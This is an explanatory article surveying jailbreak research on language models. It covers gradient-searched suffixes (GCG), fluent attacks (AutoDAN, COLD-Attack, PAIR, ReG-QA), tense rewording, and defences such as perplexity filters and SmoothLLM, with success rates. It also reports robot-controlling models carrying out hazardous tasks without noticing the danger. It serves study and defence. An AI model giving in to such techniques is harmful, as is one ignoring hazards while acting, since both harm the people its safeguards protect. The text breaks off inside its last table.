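# Semantically coherent jailbreaks: how fluent prompts outside the safety-training distribution get past refusal in language models

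## What safety training teaches a model, and where its coverage ends

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Semantically coherent jailbreaks do this with fluent, meaningful text, and some are plain questions with no visible trick. An older family of attacks instead uses nonsense strings found by automated search. Coherent jailbreaks work because developers train a chat model on an enormous range of text, then teach it to refuse in a later, much smaller stage.

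### How a model learns to refuse

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, building the reply one token at a time.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until it predicts the next token well over a huge body of text, much of it from the web. Nobody vets most of that text. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) show in *Mission Impossible* that, within their statistical framework, a model that fits its corpus closely will also reproduce the harmful behaviour in the corpus, provided harmful prompts are not too rare there. There is therefore no reason to expect a freshly pretrained model to refuse harmful prompts.

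Safety training is a kind of fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. According to Su and colleagues, developers usually train the model on examples of good replies, then train a separate reward model to predict which replies people prefer, and finally use reinforcement learning to push the chat model toward replies that the reward model scores highly. The model learns to refuse through the same process that makes it helpful, from examples that pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) call the result a refusal mechanism, meaning that the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out.

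Pretraining and safety training have since become less distinct. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports experiments that added safety material during pretraining, in some runs from the start, with almost no loss of general capability. But the models in the classic jailbreak studies mostly learned to refuse after pretraining.

Safety training teaches a model, in part, how to begin a refusal, usually with one of a few apologetic phrases. Measurements in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) suggest that it changes little else. The paper compared a safety-trained model with its counterpart without safety training by measuring the KL divergence between their predictions at each token of harmful answers. KL divergence is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ more.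 Most of the divergence was in the first few tokens. Even a model without safety training appears safe if it is just made more likely to start with a refusal phrase. Safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens therefore does little to stop a harmful answer once it has begun.

The format of a prompt also matters. In a deployed chat model, software wraps the conversation in a chat template, hidden markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Safety-training examples normally use the same template. Leong, Yin, Wang and Li (2025), cited in *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (2026), concluded that safety mechanisms tend to rely on the template's part of the input. Consistent with this, *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small version of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning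 model, treated harmful queries as academic exercises when they arrived without standard chat formatting.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

By early 2023, ChatGPT users were trading tricks for getting around its refusals, but nobody had a good explanation of why the tricks worked. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed one in *Jailbroken*. In their setup, an attacker who wants an on-topic answer to a forbidden prompt P submits an altered prompt P′ through a chat window. The attacker cannot see the model's weights or training data, or edit the conversation history. The US standards agency NIST defines a jailbreak by its purpose, as direct prompting intended to circumvent restrictions on a model's outputs (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Machine Learning*).

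Wei and colleagues trace successful jailbreaks to two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. In one family of attacks, the user asks the model to begin its reply agreeably. This request looks harmless, and instruction training penalises a model for ignoring harmless requests. After such an opening, a refusal would be unlikely in the pretraining text, so the model tends to answer.

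Wei and colleagues doubt that larger models will fix this, because the conflict is in the training objective. The objective used for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which GPT-4 builds, includes terms that penalise drifting away from the pretrained model. Even safety training therefore trades safety against staying close to the pretrained model.

The other cause, mismatched generalisation, matters most for fluent attacks. Pretraining covers more text, and more kinds of text, than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities that no safety example exercised. If a harmful request is written in a form that requires such an ability, the model understands it and answers instead of refusing. A model's coverage gap is the set of inputs it understands from pretraining but was never trained to treat safely. The standard example is Base64, an encoding that turns data into letters and digits.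 Large models learn it from the web, but safety training probably contained no requests written that way.

To test the account, Wei and colleagues ran 30 methods against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic, and against the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. They took 32 test requests from the two companies' own red-teaming, the deliberate search for faults before release, so safety training had specifically targeted these requests. They labelled every output by hand. When asked plainly, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude answered none. The best combinations of simple attacks raised these rates to 94% for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude, and for every request at least one method worked on each model. Rates were similar on another 317 requests that the researchers had not looked at while designing the attacks.

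The controls are more informative than the headline success rates. When Wei and colleagues replaced the agreeable opening with a neutral greeting, the attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. Another attack used instructions that ruled out the usual phrasing of a refusal, and its success rate fell from 25% to zero when they inverted those instructions. Both results fit the competing objectives explanation well.

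The key comparison for mismatched generalisation is between model sizes. The Base64 attack worked on 34% of requests with GPT-4 and on 3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose replies were mostly unclassifiable because it could not read the encoding. The weakness therefore appeared along with the ability to read Base64. However, the 34% comes from a version that also asks for the answer in Base64. With only the request encoded, the rate was 9% on GPT-4 and zero on Claude. Wei and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that the partly written reply affects whether the model refuses, which is also how the agreeable opening works. Both causes can therefore operate in one prompt, and a success rate does not separate them. The researchers also acknowledge that their confirmation is indirect, because they could not inspect either company's safety data.

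Claude v1.3 is an example of patchy coverage. Anthropic had apparently trained it against harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed, but other attacks succeeded. The model even refused a harmless control request in the role-play format.

The two causes are now standard terms. Vassilev and colleagues use them to classify hand-written jailbreaks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates the second as a difference between extensive capability data and relatively limited safety data, which causes safety training to overfit to the patterns it contains.

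Gaps in safety coverage may not come only from thin training data. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), student models learned to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher, in quadcopter navigation and in a customer-management task for language-model agents. The students did about equally well with either teacher on the training tasks, but those with the safe teacher had considerably more trouble on new tasks. Refusals in chat may not follow the same pattern. But if they do, safe behaviour is intrinsically harder to extend to new cases than unsafe behaviour, and extra examples will close the coverage gap more slowly than one would hope.

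### Out of which distribution?

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and the inputs it receives in use. A chat model has at least two training distributions, so the common explanation that jailbreaks are "out of distribution" means little unless someone specifies which distribution.

*Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues, 2024) maps five roughly nested regions of text. The map starts from a seed question, the plain harmful request that the model normally refuses.

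| Region | Text in it | What Addepalli and colleagues place there |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Safety-training data | The seed question, which the model refuses |
| R1 | Text close to that data | Prompts that ought to inherit the refusal |
| R2 | The pretraining distribution | Natural questions related to the seed |
| R3 | All text with meaning | Fluent prompts that someone crafted to jailbreak a model |
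| R4 | All possible text | Nonsense strings from gradient-based search |

R0 may not be fully nested inside R2, because some safety examples presumably resemble nothing on the web. The map is a schematic with no measured borders.

The farther a prompt is from R0, the more freedom the attacker has in writing it. A prompt near R0 has to keep natural wording and content, which leaves little room for changes, and refusal should generalise to it. A prompt in the outer part of R4 can be any string at all, but nonsense strings have high perplexity (a language model assigns them very low probability), so simple filters catch them. Fluent attacks in R3 escape those filters. Addepalli and colleagues still count them as far from natural text, because attackers write them for a purpose that ordinary text does not have.

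Addepalli and colleagues call their natural questions "in-distribution", while Lian and colleagues describe their fluent prompts as exploiting distributional shift. The first description is relative to the pretraining distribution and the second to the aligned distribution, the region that safety training shaped. Addepalli and colleagues say elsewhere in the same paper that their prompts involve "minor distribution shifts" from those used in safety training. Both descriptions can apply to one prompt if it falls inside R2 but outside R0 on the map. A detector that looks for text unlike the web will miss such a prompt.

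The map leaves out the region of text that a model can understand, which is wider than R2. Su and colleagues give the example of a simple question followed by random symbols, which appears in no corpus but still makes sense to a human reader, and they assume that language models can handle such prompts too. Hand-written jailbreaks also sit outside R2 on the map, yet they work, so models must understand them. The coverage gap therefore runs from where refusal stops generalising, somewhere around the edge of R1, to the limit of what the model can understand, and is not just R2 minus R0.

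### How near the edge lies

A small change in wording can take a harmful request outside the coverage of safety training. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) changed only the tense. It used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword each of 100 harmful requests as a question about the past, up to 20 times, and tested the rewordings on newer models. GPT-4o complied with one of the 100 requests when asked directly. It gave a harmful answer to 57 after a single rewording and to 88 when allowed up to 20. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with none of the direct requests, but with 53 when allowed up to 20 rewordings. GPT-4 judged these replies. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's total after up to 20 rewordings was 65 instead of 88.

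The future tense worked less well, at 61 on GPT-4o and 5 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two explanations. Safety data may contain more requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, which would be a coverage gap in the strict sense. Alternatively, models may have learned to treat questions about history as more benign, which is partly reasonable, since many such questions are harmless. The researchers also note that refusal training tends to carry over from one language to another, which makes its failure across tenses odder.

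They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the missing examples, which were past-tense requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary conversations. They tested the model on harmful behaviours that were not in the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuning increased over-refusal, the share of borderline but acceptable requests that the model turns down.

| Refusals in the fine-tuning mix | Past-tense attack succeeds | Over-refusal |
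|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

This is very direct evidence for the coverage explanation. Training on one set of topics also stopped the jailbreak on others, so the model could learn to refuse these prompts but hadn't been trained to. Patching still looks difficult, because a developer would have to think of every such variation, and each patch risks making the model refuse more harmless requests.

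The models in that study have long been superseded. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar failure in seven frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They used five hazardous tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner, and varied only the interface through which the models received them. They used little or no adversarial prompting, so these were not jailbreaks in the usual sense. When asked in text for instructions, the models refused 73% of the time. When they controlled a simulated robot, they refused 18% to 25% of the time, depending on the kind of control. On the physical robot, models that commanded the gripper's position refused in 18% of 612 trials.

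Some of this drop is unrelated to refusal. Sun and colleagues read the transcripts from the physical robot and found that the most common problem was perception, where the model misidentified the object and never saw a hazard. Better evidence comes from a simulation condition in which the controlling model received a list of the objects. When the models were told in text that they controlled a robot and only had to state a plan, they refused the burner task in 51 of 70 samples. When they had the same list and actually controlled the robot, they never refused it. On the physical robot, they went ahead with the burner task in 174 runs without once noting that the can was pressurised, could catch fire or might explode, though the same models name these dangers when asked in text.

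Refusals did not fall on every task. Both Claude models complied with every plain text request to stab the object next to a loaf of bread, which was a baby doll, while agents controlling the simulated arm refused that task about half the time. Each task had only one wording and the samples are small, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but the overall fall in refusals is large and appeared in every model.

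### Terms for measuring an attack

Most attack studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which an attack obtains a response judged harmful. Mazeika and colleagues define it for a target model f and a harmful behaviour y as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where x₁ to x_N are the attack's prompts and c equals 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The function c is the judge, usually a language model or a trained classifier. The choice of judge moves the result. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, compared six judges with expert human labels on 300 examples, and agreement ran from 56% for simple string matching to 91% for Llama-3 70B.

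Attacks also differ in the access they assume. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights. An attacker with grey-box access can't read the weights but can see the probabilities the model gives to possible tokens, and one with black-box access sees only text replies. Usage varies, though. Vassilev and colleagues count attacks that rely on output probabilities as black-box and use "gray-box" for partial knowledge of the model or its training data.

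Papers on these jailbreaks often use two test sets. HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 that are text only and 110 that combine text with an image. JailbreakBench pairs each of its 100 harmful behaviours with a benign one on the same topic, to catch models that seem safe only because they refuse everything on a sensitive subject.

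## Token-level attacks and why filters caught them

Researchers usually compare fluent jailbreaks with one earlier attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG is a token-level attack, which means it optimises individual tokens and does not require the result to make sense. It needs white-box access to at least one model and produces a suffix, a string that the attacker adds to the end of a harmful request.

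### What GCG optimises

GCG leaves the request itself unchanged. It looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing, and it does this by minimising a loss:

L(x) = −log p(y | x)

Here x is the whole prompt, including the suffix, and y is an affirmative opening. The probability of y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The loss leaves out the rest of the answer. Zou and colleagues rely on the model to continue from that opening, which fits the finding that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply.

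The target opening agrees to the request and restates it. A complete harmful answer as the target would impose one wording where many would do, and it would tie the suffix to a single request. One agreeable word alone would not be enough, because a suffix that changed the subject to a joke would also produce it.

Minimising the loss is harder for text than for images. A gradient shows how the loss responds to a very small change in the input. An attacker can make very small changes to an image's pixels, but a prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, with no intermediate values between them. Zou and colleagues found it easy to attack the continuous vectors that represent tokens inside the model, but the optimised vectors usually match no real token, so an attacker cannot enter them as text in a chat window.

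GCG instead uses the gradient as a rough guide, a linear estimate of how much each possible replacement at each position in the suffix would lower the loss. The estimate is unreliable because replacing a whole token is never a small change, so GCG uses it only to draw up a shortlist. It then runs the model on a random sample of the shortlisted replacements to find their true loss, keeps the best one, and repeats. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, worked in much the same way but picked one position in advance at each step, while GCG considers all of them. The default version of GCG uses about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix, according to *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023).

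The suffixes are nonsense because the loss doesn't reward fluency, as *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) points out. GCG keeps a replacement that lowers the loss whether or not it fits the words around it. Zou and colleagues noticed readable fragments in some suffixes, including one that roughly described how the reply should begin, but not in others.

### What it achieved in 2023

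Zou and colleagues built AdvBench, a test set of 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful behaviours for it to carry out. GCG elicited 88% of the strings from Vicuna-7B and 57% from Llama-2-7B-Chat, two small open-weight models, while AutoPrompt elicited 25% and 3%. Zou and colleagues also searched for a universal suffix by optimising one over 25 behaviours and testing it on 100 others. It worked on 98% of these with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2.

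The Llama 2 figures are more informative because Vicuna had little safety training to overcome. *COLD-Attack* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Vicuna complied with 30% of plain harmful requests and Llama 2 with 4%, as judged by GPT-4.

Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open models and then used them on commercial models whose weights they could not see. This transfer drew more attention than their other results. The table shows success rates over 388 behaviours.

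| Model | Request alone | Best short suffix | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a success if any of the suffixes worked, so it describes an attacker who can keep trying. For PaLM 2, Zou and colleagues also sampled eight replies per prompt and counted a success if any complied. The text of their paper gives slightly different figures for the two GPT models, 87.9% and 53.6%.

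GPT-3.5 may have been especially vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the source models, was trained on ChatGPT's replies, and attacks tend to transfer well between a model and another trained on its outputs. Longer searches could hurt transfer, apparently because the suffix became too closely fitted to the source models.

One informal test in the paper points towards the fluent attacks that followed. Where the suffixes had failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds per request rewording the readable part of the prompt, and nearly all of the requests then succeeded. The readable wording clearly mattered, but the test does not show what rewording would do alone, because the suffix was still attached.

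Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the results before publication, and they expected their published examples to stop working.

### Perplexity

A nonsense suffix is easy to recognise, and a language model can do the recognising. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens,

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. An equivalent calculation is to multiply the probabilities, take the reciprocal and then take the Nth root.

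Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the text's perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between three equally likely tokens. If each token had a probability of 0.001, the perplexity would be 1,000.

Perplexity does not measure what a text means. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with scores from GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. "This film is good" has a perplexity of about 137. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning but raises the perplexity only to 237, while misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises it to 1,045.

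### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas proposed one in 2023. They computed perplexity with GPT-2, according to *ArtPrompt* (2024), and *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) gives their threshold as 1,000. The filter would reject the misspelt film review, whose perplexity is slightly above that.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two versions of a perplexity filter on five open models. One measured the perplexity of the whole prompt. The other split the prompt into short windows and rejected it if any window's perplexity was too high, so that a readable request could not hide a strange suffix by lowering the average. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request. The whole-prompt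 filter let through at most 1% of GCG's prompts on any model, and the windowed filter let through none.

With that threshold, every plain harmful request passes by design. The filter is meant to remove the suffix, and the model still has to refuse the request itself. A harmful prompt that reads as normally as a plain request will also pass.

The filters also rejected harmless prompts. On average, the whole-prompt filter flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions from a standard test set and the windowed one about 9%, with a worst case of 16% for one model. Jain and colleagues thought dropping one in ten harmless queries would be untenable and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

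Jain and colleagues also tried to beat their own filters by adding a perplexity term to GCG's loss, but the search could not satisfy both aims. As the term's weight increased, the attack soon did no better than the plain request. At the highest weight where the attack still had some effect, it nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% of attempts passed the windowed one. This was encouraging, because attackers of image classifiers usually get past such combined defences easily. However, Jain and colleagues attributed the result to the weakness of the text optimisers then available, which they said might change quickly.

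### Breaking the string

Other defences alter the prompt before the model reads it. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt. A paraphrase keeps the meaning of a request but rarely reproduces a meaningless suffix. GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no attack. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of responses to ordinary instructions by 10% to 15%.

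Jain and colleagues also tried splitting the prompt into smaller tokens than usual, reasoning that a suffix depends on an exact combination of tokens. This was less effective, since GCG still worked 52% of the time on Vicuna. The splitting also raised Vicuna's compliance with plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%, which they took as a sign that refusal training works best on text in the usual tokens.

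SmoothLLM, from Robey and colleagues, exploits the same fragility more systematically. They took suffixes that worked and changed random characters. When they changed 10% of the characters, some kinds of change cut the success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1%, though the text and the caption of their figure disagree about which kinds. Readable prose keeps its meaning despite a few typos, but a GCG suffix has no meaning to preserve.

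The defence makes several copies of the prompt and changes random characters throughout each one, because the position of any suffix is unknown. The model answers every copy, a judge labels each reply harmful or harmless, and the system returns a reply from the larger group.

Voting helps because a single changed copy may miss the important characters. Let α be the probability that the attack fails on one copy. With N copies, the probability that the defence succeeds is

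Σ (N choose t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

If α is 0.8, five copies give a success probability of about 94% and ten copies give more than 99%.

Robey and colleagues derive α by assuming what they call k-instability, meaning that the attack fails if at least k characters of the suffix have changed and works otherwise. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) restates this as a condition on every possible suffix that differs from the original by at least k characters. Real suffixes meet the condition only approximately, since a few still work after many characters have changed, so the formula describes an idealised attack. It also applies only to suffix attacks.

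Using two copies, which requires one extra query, cut GCG's success rate from 98% to 14–40% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3–11% on Llama 2, depending on the kind of change. With more copies, both rates fell below 1%. Robey and colleagues then optimised GCG against a stand-in for the defended system, but the resulting suffixes were no stronger than ordinary GCG suffixes.

The defense made models somewhat worse at ordinary tasks. In one configuration, Llama 2's score on a test of physical common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) warns that changing characters can garble ordinary queries so much that the model no longer understands them. Robey and colleagues partly remedied this by having the model answer the original prompt whenever the vote found no attack. They also found that when the changes were heavy,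 models often replied that the question was a jumble of unrelated words, and several common judges wrongly counted that reply as a jailbreak.

### The first fluent attacks

In October 2023, within weeks of the paper by Jain and colleagues, two groups published attacks that got past perplexity filters. Both called their method AutoDAN, after "Do Anything Now", a well-known series of hand-written jailbreaks.

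Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, kept GCG's loss but wrote the suffix from left to right, as a language model does. GCG revises a string of fixed length, where changing an early word can spoil everything after it. AutoDAN scores each candidate token on how much it raises the probability of the agreeable opening and how likely it is to come next. The balance between the two adjusts automatically. After "thank you very", almost only "much" is plausible, so readability mostly determines the choice, while the attack term has more influence where many words would fit.

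On Vicuna-7B, the suffixes from Zhu and colleagues' method had an average perplexity of 12, compared with 287,884 for GCG's suffixes and a median of 126 for normal user prompts. Zhu and colleagues applied a filter strict enough to reject 10% of normal prompts. GCG's success rate on new behaviours fell from 96% to zero, and the rate for a version of GCG with a perplexity term fell from 87% to 21%. Their own method stayed at 88%, and a filter would have had to reject more than 90% of normal prompts to push it below 60%. Without a filter, their method succeeded slightly less often than GCG. It was also slower and still needed the model's weights.

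The suffixes also transferred better. Those generated with Vicuna-7B as the only source model jailbroke GPT-3.5 on 66% of requests and GPT-4 on 29%, compared with 17% and zero for GCG. Zhu and colleagues noticed that many of the suffixes resembled hand-written jailbreaks. Some moved the request into a fictional setting or another language, and others gave many detailed instructions about the form of the answer. These tactics fit the two causes that Wei and colleagues had proposed, mismatched generalisation and competing objectives, although the search used no examples of them. This is decent evidence that readable text can exploit many such weaknesses. But the suffixes were fluent only from one word to the next, and the printed examples wander from topic to topic.

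The other method, *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), is a genetic algorithm. It starts from a hand-written jailbreak, has a language model reword it into many variants, and scores each variant by the probability that the target model's reply opens agreeably. It then recombines sentences and words from the high-scoring variants to produce the next generation. The search uses no gradients, so in principle it needs access only to output probabilities.

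On Llama 2, the hand-written starting prompt worked on 2% of requests, GCG on 45% and the evolved prompts on 61%. A perplexity filter did not affect the evolved prompts. The method depends on its starting prompt. An early version worked on 27% of requests when it started from a generic prompt and 42% when it started from the hand-written one. Liu and colleagues report that the method did poorly when Llama 2 ran with a robust system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before a conversation.

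COLD-Attack, from Guo and colleagues, optimises a prompt for several goals at once. One term rewards an agreeable opening in the model's reply, another rewards fluency, and others can keep the prompt's meaning close to the original request or control its tone. The search adjusts continuous scores for every possible token at every position rather than swapping tokens, adds random noise to avoid getting stuck, and turns the scores into text only at the end. It also needs the model's weights. One version rewrote the request itself, leaving no suffix for a defender to remove. As judged by GPT-4, these rewrites succeeded on 74% of requests to Llama 2, compared with 4% for ordinary GPT-4 paraphrases.

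Guo and colleagues also compared the methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 50 AdvBench requests. String matching counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

| Method | Success, string matching | Success, GPT-4 judge | Perplexity | Minutes per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 90% | 68% | 5,740 | 235 |
| GCG with a perplexity term | 82% | 28% | 1,142 | 242 |
| AutoDAN (Zhu and colleagues) | 92% | 68% | 152 | 353 |
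| AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | 60% | 66% | 102 | 20 |
| COLD-Attack | 92% | 66% | 25 | 15 |

By the stricter judge, the three fluent methods did about as well as GCG, so fluency barely reduced success on this model. Simply adding a perplexity term to GCG, however, eliminated more than half of its real successes. The two success columns differ partly because GCG's search stopped as soon as the refusal phrases disappeared, which is the same test that string matching applies. On another model, Mistral, GCG scored 100% by string matching and 42% with the GPT-4 judge.

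Perplexity figures from different papers are not comparable. For GCG on Vicuna-7B, Zhu and colleagues report a perplexity of 287,884, Liu and colleagues 1,532, and Guo and colleagues 822. Each group computed perplexity with a different model, and Zhu and colleagues scored only the suffix. A perplexity threshold therefore means little without knowing which model computes the perplexity and which text it scores.

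### Attacker models that rewrite prompts

PAIR, the method from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), replaces token-level search with an attacker language model that writes a prompt, sends it to the target, reads the reply and tries again. This needs only black-box access, and the prompts are fluent because a language model writes them. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) describes TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) as another method in which attacker models refine prompts over several rounds.

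The attacker learns much less from a text reply than from a probability, so PAIR cannot push the target precisely towards a chosen opening. Its rewriting can also make the request milder, so that the target complies but the answer is no use for the original purpose. Turbal and colleagues call this the jailbreak tax. They cite Nikolić and colleagues (2025), who measured a high tax for this kind of attack and a low one for GCG.

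Turbal and colleagues argue that COLD-Attack and the AutoDAN of Liu and colleagues treat the attack loss as a rough guide, and therefore often fail to force a specific reply from better-protected models. They add that COLD-Attack loses precision when it turns continuous scores into text. They make these criticisms while introducing a rival method, and the Llama 2 results above do not show such a weakness, although Llama 2 is an old model.

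Defences built for nonsense strings were only partly effective against PAIR. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. Across four models, Robey and colleagues found that SmoothLLM cut it by 60% and a perplexity filter by 32%, whereas both had cut GCG's success rate to nearly zero.

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google found a similar split when it tested a perplexity filter on its Gemini 1.5 models. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable strings and poorly against one that produced readable text. These attacks hid instructions in emails that the model retrieved, which is a different problem from jailbreaking. Researchers still use both defences as baselines, for example in *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026).

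Low perplexity doesn't help an attack get past a defence that doesn't depend on the prompt's style. *Logit-Gap Steering* used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or harmful, to screen the replies to three kinds of suffix, some more natural than others. Llama Guard 3 blocked between 52% and 56% of the replies for each kind.

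## Ordinary questions that safety training missed: the ReG-QA study

The fluent attacks of 2023 tried to make a model comply by searching for a suffix or rewriting a prompt until it worked. In December 2024, Addepalli and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether refusal also fails on ordinary questions that nobody designed as attacks. They treated this as a test of generalisation. A model that refuses a harmful request should also refuse closely related questions, including ones a user might ask with no trick in mind.

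### Questions derived from answers

Addepalli and colleagues call their method Response Guided Question Augmentation (ReG-QA). A model without safety training answers the seed question, and another model then writes questions that those answers would fit. The new questions can include details from the answers that were not in the seed question. Neither model is told to get past a refusal, and the target model is not used until the questions are finished.

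In the baseline, Para-QA, a language model only paraphrases the seed question. This shows how often prompts get past refusal when they are reworded directly rather than generated from answers.

The threat model, meaning the set of prompts that count as a fair test, is

T(x, ε) = { x′ ∈ D_nat : 1 − cos(Enc(x), Enc(x′)) < ε }

Here x is the seed, and D_nat is the set of prompts that could occur naturally in the training distribution. These prompts must be natural in content as well as language, which excludes fluent but contrived role-play scenarios. Enc is an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors that point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so ε sets how much a prompt may differ in meaning from the seed.

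No test decides whether a prompt belongs to D_nat, so Addepalli and colleagues used likelihood as a stand-in. They had a language model compute the log likelihood of every five-word stretch of a prompt and kept the lowest value. These values averaged −48 for the seeds, −55 for ReG-QA, −58 for PAIR and −145 for GCG. By this measure, ReG-QA's questions are only slightly more natural than PAIR's prompts, but they are far shorter. They average 101 characters, compared with 502 for PAIR and 86 for the seeds.

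GPT-4o also picked ReG-QA's question as the most natural and direct for 96% of the seeds compared. This is weak evidence because GPT-4o's instructions ruled out hypothetical scenarios and meaningless symbols, which are the features that distinguish the rival attacks.

### ReG-QA against paraphrases

The seeds were the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench, and each method produced about 1,000 questions per seed. In the main comparison, Addepalli and colleagues asked the target model each question four times and counted a question as successful if at least three replies were harmful. A seed counted as a success if any of its questions succeeded.

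| Target model | Paraphrases | ReG-QA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 93% |
| GPT-4 | 41% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 36% | 82% |

The success rates in the paraphrase column are striking, since those prompts only reword the original requests. Generating answers first and then writing questions from them doubled the rate on GPT-4 and more than doubled it on Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model. The best optimised attack on JailbreakBench's public leaderboard reached 78% on GPT-4 with the same number of queries. The result doesn't seem to depend on which models wrote the questions. When the researchers used other models for both steps, success on a smaller Gemma 2 stayed between 86% and 91%.

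ReG-QA's success on GPT-4 varied widely by topic. It succeeded on all ten seeds about physical harm, compared with one for paraphrases, but on only three of the ten about disinformation. Ten seeds per topic are too few to rank the topics, though a gap as wide as ten to three is unlikely to be chance.

Addepalli and colleagues then tested three defences on GPT-3.5. One deletes words not in a dictionary, another replaces words with synonyms, and the third, SmoothLLM, changes random characters in several copies of the prompt.

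| Attack | No defence | Dictionary filter | Synonyms | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReG-QA | 95% | 88% | 84% | 82% |
| PAIR | 71% | 18% | 21% | 5% |
| GCG | 47% | 9% | 15% | 0% |

These defences detect text that is fragile or out of place, and an ordinary question contains no such text. PAIR's prompts are also fluent but mostly failed, so fluency alone does not explain the difference.

ReG-QA's resilience comes partly from the number of questions it tries, however. It has about 1,000 per seed, and a defence has to stop all of them for the attack to fail on that seed. An attack that ends with a single prompt has only one chance. SmoothLLM could have stopped most of the individual questions and the table would still show 82%.

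### One success in a thousand tries

The results for GPT-4o depend heavily on how success is defined. When Addepalli and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next token, GPT-4o gave no harmful replies to the plain seeds. Even when they asked each seed 100 times at a higher temperature, only three seeds got any harmful replies.

For the derived questions, the ReG-QA study reports success at k of n, which is the share of seeds for which at least k of the n questions jailbreak the model.

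| Working questions required, out of 1,000 | ReG-QA | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 89% | 67% |
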